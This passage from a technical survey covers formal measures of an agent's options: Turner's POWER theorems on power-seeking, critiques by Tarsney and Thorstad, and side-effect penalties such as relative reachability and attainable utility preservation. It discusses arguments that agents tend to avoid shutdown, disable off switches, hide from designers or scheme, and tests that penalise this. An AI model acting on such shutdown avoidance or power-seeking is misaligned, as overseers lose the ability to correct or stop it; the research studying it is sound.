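Empowerment gives every distinguishable result the same weight, whatever it might be worth to the agent. Another way to score a position is to ask how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues take this approach. They start from a prominent view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they represent each goal by a reward function $R$. The optimal value $V_R^*(s)$ is how well an agent in state $s$ could achieve that goal. Its average over a probability distribution $D$ of reward functions is almost the measure they want. After two adjustments they call it POWER:

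$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Rewards here depend only on the state. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. Without the subtraction, a corridor to which many reward functions assigned high reward would look powerful even if it led to a single dead end. The discount weights of all later steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The factor in front divides by this total, turning the sum into an average reward per step.

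If every state in the three rooms example has an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, room B has a POWER of 3/4, and rooms A and C have 1/2. Kreps's average over future tastes gave the same numbers for an agent that learns its payoffs inside the room. In the POWER calculation, the agent knows its rewards from the start, and only the observer who calculates POWER is uncertain about them.

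The result depends on $D$. If the only possible reward function is 1 in $x_1$ and 0 elsewhere, A and B both have a POWER of 1 and C has 1/3. Under some distributions, a state in which the agent has permanently shut down has the highest POWER.

A restricted option can also raise POWER, though by less than an unrestricted one. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but has to come straight back after each visit. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, its POWER is about 0.59. POWER would be 2/3 if the agent could stay in the neighbouring state, and 1/2 if it could never go there.

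When $\gamma$ is close to 1, POWER mostly reflects changes that the agent can't undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a step that the agent can immediately reverse therefore changes its POWER by at most 0.01. Walking from the middle of a room to a corner changes POWER little but can greatly reduce short-horizon empowerment.

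### Options as visit distributions

To compare the options in two states, Turner and colleagues record how often each policy visits every state, with later visits counting for less. This list of discounted visits is the policy's visit distribution. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in $s$, it is

$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}]$$

where $e_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up gives the value of the policy. The options in $s$ are then the set $F(s)$ of all visit distributions that some policy can produce from there.

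In the rooms with $\gamma = 0.9$, every policy makes one visit to the room itself and nine discounted visits to outcomes:

| Room | Available visits to outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 to $x_1$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 9 to $x_1$, or 9 to $x_2$, or 9 to $x_3$ | 1.58 | 3/4 |
| C | 3 to each outcome | 0 | 1/2 |

The three actions in room A all produce the same visit distribution, so they count as one option, and so do the three in room C. Some distinct visit distributions don't raise POWER either. The third action in room D tosses a coin between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives 4.5 visits to each. No reward function makes this strictly better than both reliable exits, because the average of two numbers is never higher than the larger one. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated. Room D therefore has a POWER of 2/3, the same as a room with only the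 two reliable exits.

POWER can separate cases that open-loop empowerment can't, because visit distributions cover the whole path. For example, an agent might walk through one of two halls and end up in one of two gardens. If each hall leads to its own garden, choosing a hall also determines the garden. If each hall leads to both gardens, the agent can combine the hall it likes best with the garden it likes best. Open-loop empowerment is 1 bit in both cases at any horizon, since there are always two places the agent could be, but POWER is higher in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example against empowerment, but acknowledge that one could adjust empowerment to cover whole paths, as the closed-loop version does.

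### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

As defined so far, POWER is another score for states. The main results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* are about what ordinary agents do, and proving them requires a way to compare sets of options that lead to different states.

One set contains a copy of another if relabelling the states, by swapping some pairs and leaving the rest alone, can place every element of the second set in the first. Swapping the labels A and B turns room A's only visit distribution into one of room B's, so $F(B)$ contains a copy of $F(A)$. $F(B)$ doesn't contain a copy of $F(C)$, since no relabelling turns three visits to each outcome into nine visits to one. B still has at least as much POWER as C for every reward function, because the best of three rewards is at least their average, but the theorems below don't cover this pair. Turner and colleagues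 acknowledge that irregular randomness often makes copies hard to find.

They also need to define "most" reward functions, of which there are infinitely many. They take one reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, which they call its orbit. A claim that one action is at least as good as another holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. Members under which the two actions tie count for neither side. The same definition works for distributions of reward functions, and with it Turner and colleagues prove two propositions:

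- If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions.
- If the visit distributions available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, and the agent can't get to the same places by any other action, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions.

Dominated options in the smaller set of $F(s')$ do not affect the propositions. If the larger set has an extra option that is sometimes uniquely best, the reverse claims fail.

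A graph with six states shows how this works. From a start state, an agent goes left or right. The left room leads only to an outcome $y$, and the right room leads to $x_1$ or $x_2$, as the agent chooses. Now put a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other five:

| State with the reward | Better action |
|---|---|
| Start | Tie |
| Left room | Left |
| $y$ | Left |
| Right room | Right |
| $x_1$ | Right |
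| $x_2$ | Right |

Right is better in three cases and left in two. For each case where left is better, swapping the two rooms and swapping $y$ with $x_1$ gives a case where right is better. The case with the reward in $x_2$ has no such counterpart, so right has the majority. An orbit with more varied rewards works the same way. With a 10, a 5 and four zeros, there are 30 arrangements, and for $\gamma = 0.9$ right is better in 19 and left in 11.

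The general proof uses the same swap. Write $v(F,r)$ for the value of the best option in $F$ under rewards $r$, and $\phi$ for the swap. If left is strictly better under $r$, then

$$v(F_{\text{right}}, \phi r) \;\geq\; v(F_{\text{left}}, r) \;>\; v(F_{\text{right}}, r) \;\geq\; v(F_{\text{left}}, \phi r)$$

The first step holds because the right-hand side of the graph contains a copy of everything on the left, and the swap moves the rewards to that copy. The last step holds because swapping twice changes nothing, so left after the swap is worth only as much as its copy was worth before. Right is therefore strictly better under $\phi r$. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left.

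This requires the two sides to match step by step. If left led straight to $y$, without a room in between, the agent would make 9 discounted visits to $y$ but at most 8.1 to $x_1$, and the copy would no longer exist. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because that average depends only on where the agent ends up. These agents tend to head for the part of the environment with more places to end up. In particular, for most reward functions they don't end up in any given absorbing state, provided that at least two others are available. Researchers usually model shutdown as a single absorbing state, so the theorem implies that these agents avoid shutdown under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of others available.

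Each of these agents has an ordinary reward function, whereas the designer of an empowerment agent writes option-keeping into its objective. The agents here give up their options as soon as using one of them yields more reward. The tendency to keep options open appears only when one counts how many reward functions lead to it.

### An agent with POWER as its reward

A designer could instead use POWER as a reward. Like empowerment, it would be a modal reward, and the agent would enter B. But suppose B also lets the agent wait. The agent then has a fourth thing it can do forever, and with uniform rewards B's POWER rises to 4/5, while each outcome's is only 1/2. An agent rewarded with POWER at every step therefore waits in B forever, as an agent rewarded with empowerment does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is worth 8 and leaving is worth 5.3. A job in $x_1$ that pays 6 per step would get the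 agent to leave only if the designer gave POWER a weight below 20.

Such an agent can also behave differently from most agents with ordinary rewards. Turner and colleagues give an example with three final outcomes. Going north keeps all three available, while going northeast gives up one but reaches the other two sooner. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution and $\gamma$ is close to 1, north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and northeast to 2/3, yet northeast is optimal with probability 2/3. Going north is a detour unless the agent prefers the outcome that only north leads to. POWER averages the optimal value across reward functions, while the probability of being optimal measures only how often an action is best.

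POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would follow for each reward function. If two of room B's exits have combination locks and the agent doesn't know the codes, those exits add little to its score under the second version. The agent could then raise its score by learning the codes or by moving somewhere better. Attainable utility preservation, which the next section covers, uses optimal values to penalise changes in what an agent can achieve.

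### Positions that no measure can rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict about an agent's choices without knowing its goals. Tarsney replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree and describes each position by the lotteries over final outcomes, including mixtures of those lotteries, that the agent could bring about from there. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent among all outcomes.

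Room B offers every possible lottery over the three outcomes. Room C offers only the even lottery, which lies strictly inside that set, and Tarsney proves that a random agent chooses B over C with probability 1. The agent would also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get into B instead of C. Room A offers only $x_1$ for certain, which lies on the edge of the set. An agent is more likely to choose B than A, but an agent that likes $x_1$ best is indifferent between them and would accept no risk to get into B.

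Rooms A and C are harder to compare. If only one of the three outcomes is good, A leads to it a third of the time, and in the other two thirds the agent prefers C, where it has a chance of getting the good outcome. If two outcomes are good and one is bad, the agent prefers A two thirds of the time. Which room it is more likely to choose therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it considers good. POWER doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives A and C the same score for any distribution that treats the outcomes alike. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking matches the choices of random agents for all the distributions allowed.

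Tarsney finds some truth in the argument that agents will tend to seek power, but concludes that it may predict little when each choice opens some options and closes others. The argument predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain, because such power is attractive whatever the agent wants.

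### Thorstad's objections

Turner and colleagues wrote about power because of a worry that advanced AI systems would resist shutdown and take control from people. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the worry. Defenders of the worry need to show that many kinds of agent are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that power would be useful to those agents. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

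Thorstad's "premise shifting" objection is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent is already pursuing something dangerous. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to help people or save the whales. An agent can also gain options without taking them from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by speaking up, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney adds that agents probably become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

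This objection seems correct about the mathematics. The theorems compare what one agent can reach, and everyone else appears only as part of the transition function. Whether the agent's options come at other people's expense depends on further facts about the environment.

Thorstad also asks whether the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland solves the problem, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second view but points out that it undermines the original argument,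 which also relied on counting states.

The graph with six states has the same weakness. Right had the majority because it led to two outcomes and left led to only one. If the modeller splits $y$ into three states that differ only in which sheep the agent is counting, the left room's POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and overtakes the right room's 2/3. As with the red and blue cars, the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, because rearranging rewards treats every state as equally likely to matter. A distribution that gives similar states similar rewards would avoid this, but choosing one requires some knowledge of what agents are likely to want.

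The most serious objection is that rearranged rewards may have little to do with any real agent. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values. Thorstad compares this to someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but this doesn't make the person any more likely to have become a criminal.

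Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers, which the theorems don't cover.

### Trained agents

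The best reply within this line of work considers the process that produces the agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal and considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can switch the decision from one outcome to another. If, for every setting that leads Pac-Man to the ghost, $n$ different rearrangements lead to survival instead, and no two of these rearranged settings coincide, then every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given setting) contains at least $n$ times as many settings that lead to survival as to death. When the possible outcomes are one ghost, a cherry and an apple, $n$ is 2. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that survival would not be in the minority.

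Many procedures are retargetable, including some that learn by trial and error. A procedure that always takes the same action isn't, and neither is one too weak to use the extra options. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items in the temple can send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might stay in the first room for a key when keys earn more reward than swords, and leave to find a sword when the designer swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that can teach many tasks.

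This answers the complaint that real agents are rarely optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about rearranged rewards, because the theorem still counts every rearranged setting equally, including those no designer would choose.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer by rearranging only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. They assume that an agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned to value either the coin or the end of the level. They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue. If none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, their rewards can be rearranged without changing the reward function's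 fit to the training data. If the agent can keep returning to $n$ of these states, and it discounts the future little enough, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. For a choice between shutdown and room B, which has three absorbing outcomes, the bound is 3/4.

The calculation no longer counts reward functions that training would have ruled out. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among the rest, and that the new situation shares no reachable states with the old ones. The person in Thorstad's example who helps old ladies would probably behave decently in an unfamiliar city, because people apply what they have learned to similar situations. If trained agents do this too, rewards in new states depend on rewards in the old ones.

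Turner has since come to a similar view, calling both sets of theorems "irrelevant counting arguments" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). The memo is mainly about a different argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who consider a neural network learning to add four-digit numbers. Almost all functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers on new ones, so the same reasoning implies that the network will fail to generalise, but in practice such networks do generalise. A better count would measure how much of the space of network parameters produces each kind of behaviour, which Turner says is much harder than counting functions.

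The addition example shows that what is true of most functions can be a bad guide to what training produces. It doesn't show which goals an agent will learn, and Turner doesn't claim it does. The memo also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, which the power-seeking theorems describe best.

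## Penalties for lost options: reachability and attainable utility

An agent rewarded for its empowerment or its POWER may wait in room B forever, because having options earns more reward than using them. A designer can instead keep the agent's ordinary reward and penalize it for the options it destroys. The idea comes from research on side effects. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and nobody can list in advance everything it shouldn't break. But breaking things usually closes off options, so a penalty for lost options might discourage many kinds of damage without a list.

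Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the agent's actual state falls short of the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowers the agent's reward without forbidding any action, so an agent whose task is to make an omelette can still break the eggs. Because the penalty depends on what the agent could reach, it is a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense.

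### Relative reachability

The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is the best the agent could do at getting there:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Slower routes count for less when $\gamma_r$ is below 1. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from $x$ to $y$.

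One could charge the agent $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Unfortunately, this charge reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. The agent that makes the omelette has already paid in full when it breaks the first egg, and can then set fire to the kitchen for free. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the reachability of every state from the two positions and average the losses:

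$$\text{loss}(x; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big\{0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\big\}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's actual state, $b$ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all $N$ states $y$. This is relative reachability. Take room B as the baseline, count only the three outcomes, and set $\gamma_r = 1$:

| Room | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Average loss from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
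| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Room A loses two outcomes completely, and room C loses two thirds of the reachability of each of the three. If we instead counted an outcome as reachable whenever it had any chance of happening, all three entries for C would be 1, its loss would be 0, and an agent could swap B for C without penalty. The formula avoids this mistake, but the algorithm in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments would make it in a stochastic environment, because it records a state as reachable once the agent has seen a path to it. That record is accurate only in deterministic environments like theirs.

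Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, and therefore four states, in which the penalty grows with the damage. Breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both leaves one state out of four, for a penalty of 3/4. If we extend the example to more vases, breaking $k$ of them gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the first vase adds more than all the others together and the tenth adds about 0.001. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can reach, which lowers long-horizon empowerment by exactly 1 bit, so a penalty for lost empowerment would be spread more evenly across the vases.

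However, such a penalty would miss exchanges of one option for another. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys the sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent can still reach as many states as before, so its empowerment may not change, but it can no longer reach the states with sushi. Relative reachability compares the options one by one, and gaining one does not make up for losing another. In the rooms, the penalty for moving from A to C is 2/9 because $x_1$ becomes less certain, and the penalty for moving from C to A is also 2/9 because $x_2$ and $x_3$ disappear.

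### Other people's irreversible acts

The penalty needs a baseline because an agent rewarded simply for every state it can still reach would gain by stopping other people from making irreversible changes. Suppose a hungry person is waiting for the sushi at the end of a conveyor belt. Once the person eats it, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so the agent gains by taking the plate away first. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state has the same fault, since the agent can sometimes preserve that ability by stopping someone else from removing it.

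Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, call this interference. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the extra reward for its options. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy, which represents what happens by default. In their smallest example, the world moves by default from a state $x_0$ to a state $x_1$ and can't move back, but the agent can hold it in $x_0$, from which both states are reachable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent rewarded for reachability will hold it there unless $x_1$ is at least ten times as likely as $x_0$ to be a future goal.

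Comparing the agent's options with those in a baseline state can remove this incentive, depending on the baseline:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

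With the starting-state baseline, the agent still interferes, because it is penalized for the missing sushi no matter who ate it. The inaction baseline avoids this penalty because the person also eats the sushi in the comparison state.

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, when it happens. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

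The baseline also affects how large the penalty for losing an option is. Suppose the agent is in room B, where it can wait, and a job in $x_1$ gives a reward of 6 per step. Leaving for $x_1$ is worth 54 in task reward but loses two of the three outcomes. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of $2\beta/3$ once, so it takes the job if $\beta$ is below 81. Under the inaction baseline, it receives that penalty at every step, for a total of $6.7\beta$, so it takes the job only if $\beta$ is below 8.1. If $\beta$ is above the threshold for the baseline in use, the agent waits forever.

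Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on small gridworlds. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a box that blocks the way to a goal, where the shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good, and an off switch that the agent can disable. For relative reachability with discounting, the results were:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi alone | fail | pass | pass |
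| Doesn't put the vase back | pass | fail | pass |
| Keeps the box out of the corner | pass | pass | pass |
| Leaves the off switch alone | pass | fail | not run |

Without discounting, relative reachability also passed the vase test under the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent receives no penalty that it could later offset. The simpler penalty for being unable to return failed the box test under every baseline, since any push makes the starting position unreachable. It passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but only because the belt moves whatever the agent does, so the penalty was already at its maximum.

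For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. A pass means that some value of $\beta$ produces the right behaviour, but a designer who hasn't foreseen the side effect has no such score to help find that value.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, and computing it exactly requires comparing all pairs of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead ask how well the agent could still do at a set of other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent the reward

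$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing for one step. The denominator keeps the penalty the same if all the auxiliary rewards double, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the designer's intended goal. Turner and colleagues hypothesize that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with its ability to achieve others. For example, broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the intended one, and the designer can correct a badly specified reward before the damage is permanent.

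Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. To compare them in the rooms, suppose that doing nothing would take the agent into one room, but the agent goes to another. The AUP column uses three auxiliary rewards, each giving 1 for reaching one of the outcomes, and averages the changes without rescaling. The last column assumes independent uniform rewards, as before.

| Default room | Room chosen | Relative reachability | AUP | Change in POWER |
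|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/4 |
| B | C | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/4 |
| A | B | 0 | 2/3 | +1/4 |
| A | C | 2/9 | 4/9 | 0 |

AUP penalizes an agent as much for moving from A to B as for moving from B to A, although the first move gives it two more options. This would be an odd way to value flexibility for its own sake, but Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because people must also be able to correct the agent. Suppose the designers are about to shut it down. The agent can't pursue any goal once it is shut down, so it could achieve far more by hiding in the factory than it could by default. If AUP penalized only losses, hiding would incur no penalty. Because AUP penalizes all changes, the agent incurs a large penalty for hiding, and also for shutting itself down when nobody has asked.

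Penalizing the agent for gains also penalizes improvements that people would welcome, which Krakovna and colleagues give as a reason for caution.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the AUP agent on five gridworlds. The agent should push a crate aside without wedging it in a corner (Options), avoid bumping into a person (Damage), leave its off switch working (Correction), rescue a vase without putting it back on the belt (Offset), and let a moving pallet reach the person it is heading for (Interference). The full agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

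| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
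| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with no penalty passes the last two tests because they check for bad behaviour that a penalty can cause. Turner and colleagues don't conclude from the table that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains. They consider AUP's main advantage to be that it needs only a few value functions. In the Options gridworld, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

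### Delayed effects and the open door

AUP without a model failed the off-switch test because its formula compares acting with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is calculated as if it will. Disabling the switch immediately therefore changes the attainable value by only 1. Compared with shutting down, the change is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 for the discount factor in these experiments.

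The stepwise baseline has a similar difficulty with any delayed effect. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline doesn't penalize the break. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for many steps, and what would happen if it skipped the action too. The vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

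In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that rollouts don't fix. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can close the door behind it, at the cost of an extra step. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the following happens:

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing from then on, the vase would break, so it pays for the vase at once.
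2. The agent stands outside with the door open. The default is now that the vase breaks, so walking away costs nothing.
3. Closing the door would save the vase, but the agent doesn't get its payment back, so it walks away.

AUP makes this worse. Closing the door leaves the agent better able to pursue goals that involve the vase than doing nothing would, so AUP would penalize the agent a second time.

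The inaction baseline handles the door correctly. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would be intact, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for a broken vase unless it prevents the damage. But the same baseline led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action, and we want it to do so only when the effect wasn't part of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make that distinction. If the agent earns reward for every step on which the vase is safe, and not just for the moment of rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back. This seems reasonable, since the designer has to specify the task anyway.

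Doing nothing can also be a poor default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car removes no options compared with crashing.

### Future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both began as plausible formulas. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward starts from a reason to care about side effects, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. When the current task ends, the agent imagines drawing a new task $i$ with probability $F(i)$, where each task is to reach some goal state. Its extra reward is

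$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal $i$ from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. If the only future task is to return to the start, the reward becomes the ordinary reward for reversibility.

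In this form the agent would take the sushi, so Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state $s'$. Both agents set off for the goal, and the task counts as finished only when the slower one arrives. The expectation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

If the reference agent can't reach a goal, the agent gains nothing by keeping that goal within its own reach. In a deterministic world, the later of the two arrivals can never come before the reference agent's, so no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy. This removes the incentive to interfere, and the incentives then match those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

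This argument fails when outcomes are random, as the rooms show. Suppose the default is room C and there is no discounting. If our agent also goes to C, each agent reaches a given outcome with probability 1/3, and both reach it with probability 1/9. If our agent goes to B, it can reach any goal, so both succeed with probability 1/3. The agent therefore prefers B even though no task requires it. For random environments, Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the two agents under the same random events. Two agents in C would then always get the same outcome, both would succeed with probability 1/3, and the preference for B would vanish. This can be done in a simulator by fixing the random seed, but they don't know how to do it elsewhere.

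They compared the rewards on gridworlds that included two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes on the way. The numbers are average side effects per episode, or acts of interference for the sushi:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 boxes and coins | 3 boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
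| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In this vase test, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. The reversibility agent walks around it, but has no reason to protect the boxes because collecting a coin is already irreversible. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. For the exact agents, Krakovna and colleagues set $\beta$ to the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward. This choice no longer depends on a hidden safety score, so a designer could make it in practice, which makes these results more convincing than the 2018 ones.

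### Larger environments and language models

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die around the agent. Their single auxiliary reward was the output of a neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the game into one number. They tested whether the agent would leave patterns of green cells alone when it could see them but nobody had specified that disturbing them was a side effect.

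On the task with the most randomness, AUP caused 39% of the side effects of a standard agent and earned 111% of its reward. On an easier task without randomness, it caused about 28% of the side effects. It did less well on the other two tasks, causing about three quarters of the side effects on one and 63% on the other, where it also earned less reward. An agent penalized for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in some static levels, where the side-effect score is close to a count of changed cells, but it usually earned no reward on the random task.

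Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary reward worked and that four or eight worked worse. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. That would support the original hypothesis. But if it were true, a reward based on a random projection of the screen should also have worked, and it helped much on only one task. The penalty weight $\lambda$ also had to be chosen carefully, because at high values the agent stopped moving.

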